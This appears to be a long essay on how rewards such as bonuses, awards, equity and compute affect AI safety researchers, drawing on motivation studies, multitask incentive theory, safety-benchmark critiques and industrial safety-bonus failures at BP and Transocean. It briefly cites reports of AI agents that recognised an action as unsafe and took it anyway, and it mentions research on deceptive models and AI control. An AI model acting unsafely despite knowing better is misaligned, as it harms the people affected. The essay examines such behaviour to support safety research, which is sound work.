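The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that a reward's effect on motivation depends on how people interpret it. If they think it is meant to control them, they feel that the work is less their own choice. If they take it as a sign that they did the work well, they feel more competent and want to continue. In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined the results of 128 experiments. When people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, they were less inclined to continue once the reward stopped. Unexpected rewards and payments that didn't depend on the task had no clear effect, and praise generally increased interest.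 Most of the experiments used short tasks, such as puzzles, and the participants were students or children.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole add that a large bonus may suggest to staff that the task is unpleasant, or that their manager doesn't trust them to do it otherwise. The bonus also makes it harder for people to show that they acted on principle. If a company paid $50,000 for every report of a dangerous flaw, colleagues might wonder whether a researcher who filed one was worried about the flaw or wanted the money.

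When a reward crowds out people's own motivation, their effort doesn't always fall, because the reward also gives them a reason to work. Effort falls if the reward adds less motivation than it displaces, or if the company later removes the reward and the original motivation doesn't return. Neither is much of a risk for a safety researcher on a good fixed salary. A bonus for each completed test is riskier, because it could lead researchers to treat the search for dangerous behaviour as piecework.

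Rewarding researchers with computing power is less likely than a bonus to weaken their own motivation to do the work. A researcher who receives more chips after an interesting result can do more of the work that produced it. The reward is useless to someone who doesn't want to do the research, so it's hard to mistake for a bribe. It can still feel like control if executives attach it to a topic the researcher considers pointless.

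### Why awards work in some places and backfire in others

Recognition costs little and works very well in some settings. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Jana Gallus, 2017) describes an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many of its new volunteer editors. Randomly chosen newcomers from a group of about 4,000 received an award. It carried no money, and most recipients used pseudonyms, so it could do little for their careers. The award raised the share who were still active the following month by about a fifth, and some effect remained a year later.

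Recognition can improve paid workers' performance too. For *Employee Recognition and Performance* (2016), Christiane Bradler and colleagues hired more than 300 people for three hours of data entry. After two hours, they unexpectedly handed out thank-you cards in some groups. Performance rose in the last hour, and it rose most when only the best workers in a group received a card. Most of the improvement came from workers who hadn't received one. The cards may have shown them what good work looked like, which they then tried to match. The experiment ended an hour later, so it can't show whether the same people would have grown resentful after a year of seeing others recognized.

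In *The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards* (2021), Carly Robinson and colleagues report an experiment with 15,329 pupils in American schools who had each had at least one month of perfect attendance. Some pupils received a surprise award for that month, which increased their absences in the next month by about 8%. Others were told they could earn an award for perfect attendance in a coming month. This offer made no difference on average while it was available, and attendance fell after it ended.

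Follow-up surveys suggested that the award led pupils to think they had missed less school than their classmates and attended more than the school expected, so they felt free to take a day off.

*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (2016), by Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce, describes similar trouble at an industrial laundry company. One of its five plants began to enter workers with perfect attendance in a monthly draw for a gift card. Punctuality improved, but mainly while workers were still eligible for the draw. Workers who had been punctual before the scheme, or who were especially productive, became 6–8% less productive. Productivity across the whole plant fell by an estimated 1.4%. The researchers suspect that good workers resented a prize for something they had already been doing without one. The evidence is weaker than in the other studies because managers did not choose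 the plant at random, although the researchers could compare it with the other four. The result also illustrates the multitask problem, in which a reward for work that is easy to measure draws effort away from other work.

Surprise awards helped on Wikipedia and in data entry but increased absences in schools, so advance notice alone doesn't explain why the results differ. Promised awards carry an extra risk, because people can aim for them and stop once they can no longer win. Scarcity helped in data entry, where a card for the best workers showed others a standard they could try to reach.

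A better explanation is what the award implies about normal conduct. Nobody has to edit Wikipedia, so thanking an editor doesn't suggest that other people are neglecting a duty. But attending school and arriving at work on time are duties, so an award for either suggests that many people fail to do it and that no one can expect them to.

An AI company has to be careful about which safety work it celebrates. Awards suit discoveries that a company can't demand, such as a new way to catch a model that conceals its reasoning. They are a bad way to encourage engineers to run required tests or report problems, because an award would make those duties look optional. An award for the safety team could also make safety look optional for everyone else.

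The effects measured in schoolchildren and laundry workers are a poor guide to the size of any effect on highly paid researchers. A gift card would mean little to someone with millions of dollars in stock, and missing a day of school doesn't put a career at risk. The reasons for those effects are more applicable. Researchers also infer from awards what their employer expects, and they probably care more about professional reputation than a pseudonymous Wikipedia editor does. An award from an executive who understands the work may matter to them even when extra cash doesn't. This is a guess based on how scientists behave elsewhere, and nobody appears to have tested it with AI safety staff.

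### Safety as a reason to join or leave

AI companies already compete for recruits partly on their commitment to safety. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over its priorities, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to do almost the same job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that commitment to safety might become important in the competition for staff. Others had made the same move before him, and Anthropic's founders included executives who had left OpenAI because they thought it was putting commercial products first. Lazzaro doesn't say what either of Leike's jobs paid, so the case can't show how much money a company's commitment to safety is worth to a recruit.

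A reputation for safety can help a company hire other engineers as well as safety researchers. Lazzaro suggests that engineers may avoid a company they consider reckless because they fear being blamed for a harmful product. But the people this reputation attracts may spend their careers making models more capable, so a company that wants it to increase safety research needs safety jobs for them to take.

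Some researchers leave frontier companies for organisations that examine them from outside. In September 2026 Joe Benton and Josh Engels, two safety researchers who had worked at frontier AI companies, moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how capable and dangerous AI models are. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so equity can't have attracted them. They may have wanted independence, different research or new colleagues. Two moves are too few to establish a trend, but raising pay will not keep everyone. If researchers want to publish findings that their employer can't veto, a retention bonus increases the money they give up by leaving but doesn't give them that freedom.

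Anthropic's leaders are reportedly worried that staff have too much to gain from staying. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was aiming for a value of $2 trillion in its public share sale, which would make many of its more than 2,500 employees rich. Staff software engineers could already earn base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. Dario Amodei is reportedly concerned about whether the company can keep people who are committed to its mission while offering such large financial rewards.

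Fore, citing Axios, reports that interviewers at Anthropic now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had answered honestly and said they would not be happy.

The interview question makes sense if pay no longer filters out applicants who don't care about the mission. In Zambia, the selection panels could give far more weight to skill than to public spirit and still hire committed people, but a company offering millions of dollars in stock can't assume it would do the same. However, interview answers are easy to rehearse, and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired. The question could favour people who are good at sounding selfless over those who are honest about wanting to be paid.

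A better test, based on Stern's method, would be to see what people choose when they have real alternatives. A company could let new safety staff exchange some of their stock for guaranteed research time or chips. Their choices would reveal more about their motives than interview answers do, but only if the company offered the exchange after hiring them. Otherwise candidates would learn which choice to make, just as they learn what to say in interviews.

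High pay might displace the mission by attracting people who mainly want money, as in the Zambian model when pay becomes high enough. Equity might also displace it among people who joined for other reasons, because it can give them a conflict of interest even if their intrinsic motivation hasn't weakened.

Giving the money away only partly solves this problem. Anthropic's seven co-founders have committed to donating 80% of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive. But someone who plans to fund malaria nets or safety research with Anthropic shares still wants those shares to rise in value.

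Wealth can also make people more independent. A researcher who has sold enough stock to live on can refuse an order, resign in protest or take a job at a nonprofit. The employees most likely to do so are those who care more about the mission than about further gains, so a company that makes its staff rich could lose the people it most wants to keep. Stock that vests slowly would delay their departure but wouldn't give them a reason to do good safety work. Interesting problems, enough chips and some influence over what the company does with the results are more likely to motivate them.

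## How rewards affect which safety problems researchers choose

A reward can change which problems researchers work on without changing how much they care about safety. The usual danger is that they choose work whose results are easy to count and neglect harder questions.

### The multitask problem

Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expect teachers to drill whatever the test covers and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this dispute to introduce a general model of jobs with several tasks. They showed that the critics can be right even if the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. A bonus raises effort, but it also draws attention away from the tasks it doesn't reward.

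Suppose a safety researcher divides their effort between work the company can measure, e1, and work it can't, e2. The measured work might be raising a test score, and the unmeasured work might be looking for a kind of deception that nobody has thought to test for. The researcher values each unit of either at 1, and the effort costs them

½(e1² + e2²) + 0.5·e1·e2

The last term makes each task harder the more the researcher does of the other. Without a bonus, they work on each task until the added burden of one more unit equals its value to them, so e1 + 0.5·e2 = 1 and e2 + 0.5·e1 = 1. Both efforts equal 0.67. If the company pays a bonus of 0.5 for each unit of e1, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes 1.5. Measured work (e1) rises to 1.33 and unmeasured work (e2) falls to 0.33.

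| | e1 | e2 | Value to safety if both count equally | Value if e2 counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Bonus on e1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Bonus on both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tasks help each other, no bonus | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tasks help each other, bonus on e1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 5 | 9.67 |

For each extra unit of measured work (e1), the researcher does half a unit less unmeasured work, so the bonus does harm whenever unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much per unit. A manager who sees only e1 will think the bonus doubled the researcher's output.

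The last two rows reverse the sign of the final cost term, so doing one task makes the other easier. For example, someone who earns a bonus for how well their tool reads a model's internal states may also come to understand the model better, in which case the bonus increases both kinds of work. It also helps if the company finds a way to measure e2 and pays for both tasks, although a poor measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and people want compensation for that risk.

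Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus when only one task is measurable:

(B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are what an extra unit of each task is worth to the employer. C11 and C22 are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C12 is how much harder each task gets as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the random error in the measure. The numerator is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. In the example it is 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, so the best bonus would be a penalty. Companies are unlikely to fine employees for improving a score, and employees could easily avoid the fine by holding the score down, so the practical choice is to pay no bonus.

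Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is best for some jobs, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Their example is a home renovation that is worth nothing to the owner without care and attention to detail, which the contract can't measure. A bonus for finishing on time would draw effort away from that care and attention. The argument assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. This is probably true of researchers who chose safety work because they believe in its purpose, provided that rewards haven't crowded out that motivation.

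A company can also encourage work it doesn't measure by paying less for the work that competes with it. An engineer who has to launch a product and also look for dangerous behaviour in it may look harder if the company reduces the launch bonus. Reducing that bonus could work better than adding one based on the number of checks, which the engineer can earn by doing quick checks.

Under the model, it is also better to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Engineers who build filters could then receive performance bonuses, while researchers looking for unknown forms of deception receive a fixed salary. That salary would have to match what the engineers typically earn including bonuses, or the company would again pay less for the work that is hardest to measure.

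### Benchmark scores

Most of what a company could reward in safety research is a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The most tempting proxy is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, because a higher score looks like progress.

In 2024 it was unclear how many safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), using 26 chat models. They combined the models' scores on 12 general tests, including school mathematics and medical questions, into the single capabilities score that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the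 same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
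| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely. A team with a bonus tied to scores on ETHICS, one of those benchmarks, could have collected it by waiting for the company to train a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety.

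Small technical choices, such as how to measure calibration, can decide what a reward pays for. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also measures accuracy. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

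The findings gave researchers a reason to prefer problems that greater capability would leave unsolved or make worse, such as sycophancy. But a benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't establish whether the benchmark is good or whether the property it measures is important. A rule that safety methods be tested on one fixed model avoids much of the confusion, but Ren and colleagues observed that researchers tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

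Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of a model's behaviour would be less correlated with capability than tests of its knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, supports this suggestion. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability as rated by users. The distinction between behaviour and knowledge matters for rewards because a bonus for teaching models to recognise danger might not stop them from acting dangerously. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several benchmarks have found agents that recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

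Researchers have also found scores that a useless system could earn. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so that model scores 0.69.

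A monitor that flags every record as unsafe got a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.70. A team rewarded for F1 could therefore do well with a monitor that nobody could use. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records would fix this, because flagging everything would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

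The benchmarks also give conflicting results about which models are safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it identified only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of the harmful task an agent completes, so a model may look safe because it is too weak to finish.

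Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between the two tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. This is also a reason not to read much into small differences in the 2024 correlations, which came from 26 models that are now old.

A good score may come from another team's work. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because their companies' filters blocked every prompt before the model ran. Scores that depended on the models' own behaviour ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The filters do protect anyone who reaches the model through them, but a bonus for the score would reward the people who trained the model for the filter engineers' work.

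The broadest criticism of safety benchmarks is that they rarely look for unforeseen risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and classed 170 as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers and only two as searches for risks that nobody had foreseen. A company that pays for benchmark points therefore pays almost entirely for work on known problems. In the worked example, the search for unknown problems would be e2.

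Improving one score can also worsen another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness. Benchmarks become a problem when someone's pay depends on the result, but they are still useful for finding faults, and a manager will learn more from several scores, including one for false alarms, than from a single number.

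### Flaws found, safeguards shipped and papers published

Paying researchers for each flaw they find is appealing because a company can fix the flaws it knows about, but it encourages them to report 50 variations on one trick instead of spending months on a failure that would matter more. Grading flaws by severity helps if the grades are sound. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

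Paying a team for a *low* number of flaws would be worse, because the easiest way to reduce the number is to stop looking for flaws or stop reporting them. Bonuses for low injury rates create the same incentive.

Safeguards can protect people directly, so counting safeguards shipped is in one respect better than counting flaws found. But the count is a poor measure of how much harm the safeguards prevent. A filter may block requests that hardly anyone makes, or block so many harmless requests that product teams switch it off.

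Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that request is in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Sexual requests were also about 119 times as common. The formula therefore implies one failure in roughly 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

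An engineer rewarded on this basis would work on sexual content first. That might be a mistake, because the formula leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. It also relies on real requests being as easy to refuse as the test prompts. Even so, it is better than counting safeguards, because it at least estimates how often the company's model fails in use.

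Papers are the easiest output to count, but they are also easy to relabel. Ren and colleagues describe research that people treat as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, but that would look like ordinary capabilities research if it had other authors. A bonus for safety papers would give researchers another reason to word their titles and abstracts so that the work sounds like safety research. It would also penalise researchers whose most useful results should stay secret because they would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues suspect that this need for secrecy applies especially to robustness research, which tries to make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs.

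### What companies have chosen to study

No company has published enough about its internal rewards to show how they affect what its researchers choose to study. The nearest evidence is the topics companies publish on. In their 2024 count of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each topic in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness.

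| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Helps avoid prohibited answers | Large and quick |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers more than customers | Could satisfy rules on explaining decisions, or invite them | Indirect |
| Robustness | 10 | Avoids embarrassing failures | Some uses demand proof of reliability | Opens up high-stakes uses |
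| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Supports claims of safety | Governments increasingly want them | May help improve models |
| Models built to misbehave | 1 | Could alarm the public | Could prompt new rules and legal liability | Small |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Hard to know whom to blame for failures | Hard to write rules for | Growing as agents spread |
| AI control | 0 | Noticed mainly by experts | No relevant rules found | Mostly allows wider deployment |

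The pattern fits the multitask problem. Work on human feedback soon brings benefits that a company can see. Building a deceptive model to study deception could create proof that the company knew of a danger, which a court might use against it after an accident. But Delaney and colleagues judged these incentives themselves when they already had the paper counts, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also point out that Anthropic's history and values, rather than commercial pressure, may explain why it wrote most of the interpretability papers.

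When companies test their models for dangerous properties, they may profit from designing tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Hiring outsiders to design the tests doesn't fully solve this if companies prefer those whose tests are easier. A company that rewards its staff for developing tests for dangerous properties should therefore reward them for catching problems that earlier tests missed, not for the number of models that pass.

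*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger sample of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where models in use may do serious harm. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had eight papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

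Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives, including the fear that research on harm from existing products will be used in lawsuits, and a preoccupation with catastrophic future risks. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because only 6% of the universities' papers covered the high-risk areas. The search also matched only keywords in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed relevant work that used other terms. In the same data, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

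Delaney and colleagues worry mostly that companies neglect future dangers, while Strauss and colleagues worry that they neglect harm people are suffering now. But their data are compatible. Companies seem to publish most on making the next model behave well before its release, which is also the safety work that helps the product most.

No 2026 count repeats Delaney and colleagues' breakdown by company and topic. The closest, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences. It found 2,328 safety papers, which rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51.

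Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, and training models to behave as intended had 457. Interactions between AI systems had 45 papers, control had nine, and models built to misbehave had five. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would continue to neglect interactions between AI systems and models built to misbehave. The conference figures are consistent with that but can't confirm it, since they cover the whole field and leave out work published elsewhere, such as several pieces on deliberately misbehaving models that Anthropic has put on a separate alignment blog.

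*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify 378 publications from the three companies by title. The share devoted to safety seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling sharply at Anthropic. Readers objected that the count had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, and that companies keep secret most of their research on improving language models. A company could raise its safety share on this measure by publishing less of that research, without doing any more safety research.

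Counts of papers across the whole field suggest that its priorities have changed, but the counts show different changes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that research aimed at understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting them rose from 18% to 60% as chatbots came into wide use. In the conference count, by contrast, resistance to attacks was the largest topic in 2020–2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The early percentages are uncertain because there were so few papers; the conference count found only 26 safety papers in 2020. The change since then may reflect what researchers are rewarded for, or only that chatbots created new problems to study.

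A company considering a premium for safety work that brings in little revenue can look for candidates in the table of motives. Research on control and on models built to misbehave offers a company little under any of the three motives. But neglect alone doesn't justify a premium. Theoretical research on the nature of intelligent agents has almost disappeared from the field's papers, and one of its main supporters, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved away from it after losing confidence that it would produce results in time. Someone with technical judgement has to decide whether a topic is neglected because it doesn't pay or because the research doesn't work.

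### Rewarding research that may fail

The safety research that is hardest to measure is often also the most uncertain. A researcher who expects a performance review in 12 months has good reason to choose a familiar method that will produce something by then.

The economist Gustavo Manso analysed this choice in 2011. In a simplified version, a researcher has two years. A familiar method succeeds 60% of the time each year. A new method has a 45% chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every year; otherwise it always fails. If the new method fails in the first year, the researcher can return to the familiar one for the second. The table shows how many bonuses the researcher can expect under different terms.

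| Terms | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each success, dismissal after a failed first year | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Bonus for each success, secure job | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Bonus only for success in the second year, secure job | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The threat of dismissal makes the familiar method the better choice for the researcher, even though the new one should produce more successes over the two years. With job security, the new method becomes slightly better for the researcher. It becomes clearly better if the employer ignores the first year's results, because early failure then doesn't hurt the researcher and what they learned still helps them. Manso concluded that employers who want new ideas should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay for long-run success. They also need to commit to those terms in advance and tell people promptly how their work is going.

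Florian Ederer and Manso tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2013, in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They started with a previous manager's recipe, price and location, which were profitable but not the best available. Some participants received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from every round, and some a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only. The last group explored more and was more likely to find the best location. In other versions of the experiment, the threat of early dismissal discouraged exploration, and paying dismissed participants reduced this effect. Research on deception in AI models seldom gives feedback as quick and clear as a lemonade stand does.

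A 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding working scientists. During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funded biomedical researchers in five-year terms. It chose people rather than projects, let them change direction, gave detailed feedback and usually renewed their first appointment. NIH grants were typically shorter and tied to a particular project, and renewal depended more on recent results.

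Azoulay and colleagues compared the institute's investigators with similar scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Judging by that comparison, the investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect this increase in both successes and failures if the investigators were taking bigger risks.

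The institute didn't choose its investigators at random, and it may have picked scientists who were about to do their best work anyway. Its money and prestige could also have helped, apart from the freedom it gave them. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of support can accompany excellent research, but weaker evidence of how much tolerating failure contributed.

An AI company could offer safety researchers similar terms: a fixed salary, a guaranteed supply of chips and a review after two or three years. Five years is probably too long in a field where models change every few months. Reviewers would judge whether the question mattered and whether the researcher searched competently, so a well-designed search for deception that found none would count in the researcher's favour. To discourage coasting, colleagues could review the work every few months and advise the researcher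 to drop an approach they were no longer learning from, without cutting their pay for trying it.

Large rewards for success can still make sense if the company decides on them after the work is done, because researchers can't tailor a project to a measure that nobody has chosen yet. But such awards depend on the judgement of whoever gives them, who may favour friends or findings that suit the company, so people outside the researcher's chain of command should help decide.

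## What happened when other industries paid for safety

Factories, mines, refineries and drilling companies have tied pay to safety for decades. Most paid for low injury rates, which are easy to measure. But workers can lower the rate by not reporting injuries, and even an accurate rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

### Bonuses for low injury rates

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, looked into whether these bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes rate-based schemes, which reward workers for reporting few injuries (for example, with $100 each after a year without any), from behaviour-based schemes, which reward particular acts, such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had a rate-based scheme in 2010 and 14% had a behaviour-based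 one. Nearly three-quarters of the rate-based schemes rewarded workers for reporting no injuries at all.

Customers may add to the pressure, because some ask for a manufacturer's injury rate before they sign a contract. Of the contractors whose customers had asked, 38% had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the others. Company size may explain part of this gap, since large manufacturers were more than three times as likely as small ones to have such a scheme.

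Group rewards give workers the strongest reason not to report injuries. Suppose each of 20 workers will receive $100 if nobody on the team reports an injury. A worker who reports a cut hand loses $100 and costs their colleagues another $1,900. Experts told GAO that workers were most likely to hide an injury when it was minor and the reward was large.

There is little research on this. GAO found six American studies of incentive schemes published between 2001 and 2011, of which only two examined injury reporting. Neither found an effect on it. Only one of the two covered rate-based schemes, and it asked nurses how often people at their workplace reported injuries, which they may not have known or remembered. Researchers rarely have access to medical records, so they usually can't identify workers who didn't report their injuries.

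Three of the six studies linked incentive schemes to lower injury rates, but recorded injuries fall both when work becomes safer and when workers stop reporting them. Serious injuries are hard to hide, so if only minor injuries become rarer, workers are probably concealing them. A study of a large retail chain, which GAO also reviewed, found signs of this after the company began drug-testing workers who had accidents. The testing was a threat rather than a bonus, but both give workers a reason not to report injuries.

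Under-reporting appears to be common. *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information*, an article in the mining magazine E&MJ, cites estimates that about 60% of workplace injuries never reach government databases. Fear of losing a reward is one of several explanations, so bonuses can't account for all of the under-reporting.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has changed its position on these schemes. Its 2016 rules barred employers from discouraging injury reports, and it warned that withholding a bonus from someone who reported an injury could violate those rules. In 2018 OSHA clarified that employers could reward low injury rates if they also encouraged workers to keep reporting, for example by rewarding people who identified hazards. OSHA did not base this revision on new proof that the bonuses were harmless.

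How a company treats safety overall probably matters more than any one scheme. Three of the four studies GAO found on safety culture and reporting concluded that workers were more likely to report injuries or accidents where the culture was good. All four had weaknesses, such as non-random samples.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery had been paying its workers for low injury rates. Its rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average, according to Psych Safety's *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators*, which summarises a paper by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins.

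*Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, vehicle accidents and electric shocks, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions that begin when a plant loses control of dangerous materials. Most injuries come from personal safety hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company manages those, and a refinery can have a low injury rate while its pipes corrode.

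BP's Texas City refinery tracked incidents in which material escaped from its equipment, and these rose by 52% between 2002 and 2004. But the safety part of the workforce bonus, a tenth of the total, depended on recordable injuries. After the injury rate improved in 2004, BP made an additional payment to the whole workforce despite three deaths, two of them in process accidents.

BP then appointed an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that the company had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Managers' annual bonuses depended mainly on "performance contracts", which set yearly targets for profit, production, environmental performance and injuries. Neither these contracts nor BP's other variable pay had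 included a target for process safety.

The yearly timetable made this worse because a manager who cut spending on inspections saved money at once, while the damage might take years to appear. After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, the company's own task force had already found that "cost pressures inhibited staff from asking the right questions; eventually staff stopped asking".

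The bonuses were at most a contributing cause of the explosion. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents emphasises cost-cutting in the 1990s and a 25% cut in fixed spending that BP's chief executive ordered soon after BP acquired the refinery. Paying bonuses for fewer injuries didn't cause those cuts, but it helped executives believe the refinery was safe and gave managers no financial reason to protect the inspection budget.

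BP's punishments after the accident were uneven. Its chief executive's bonus was 40% smaller than the previous year's despite record financial results, and the Baker panel inferred that the accident was part of the reason for the cut. Senior refining executives' bonuses averaged 13% less than those of their peers elsewhere in BP. The company fired six people over the accident, all hourly workers or low-level supervisors. By the time the panel reported, BP was adding process safety measures to its managers' contracts and variable pay.

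### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil flowed from the well for months. The company nevertheless told its shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

Transocean (2011) explained how it calculated executives' cash bonuses in a letter to the US securities regulator. A quarter of the bonus depended on safety, split equally between two measures. The first was the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches.

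The second measure scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Nine deaths scored 270, the same as 270 incidents that could have led to nothing worse than minor first aid. The company had about 120 other rigs, so ordinary improvements across the fleet could outweigh the deaths on one rig. Neither measure counted the oil spill.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Result under the formula | Result after the board's cut | Contribution to the final bonus |
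|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 95.2% of target | 0% | 0 |
| Potential severity | 12.5% | 134.8% | 134.8% | 16.9 points |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| New rigs | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | 187% | 187% | 28 points |

(The letter prints 173% for the software, but its own scales give 187%, which is also the figure needed to reach the total.)

The safety part of the formula paid 115% of its target in the year of the disaster. The chief executive, Steve Newman, proposed cancelling the payment for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed. The executives still received 44.8% of their target bonuses, all of it from safety and the software project. Newman's bonus was $374,062 (Insurance Journal, 2011), so about $141,000 of it was for safety. After the newspapers noticed, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for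 the families of the dead (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

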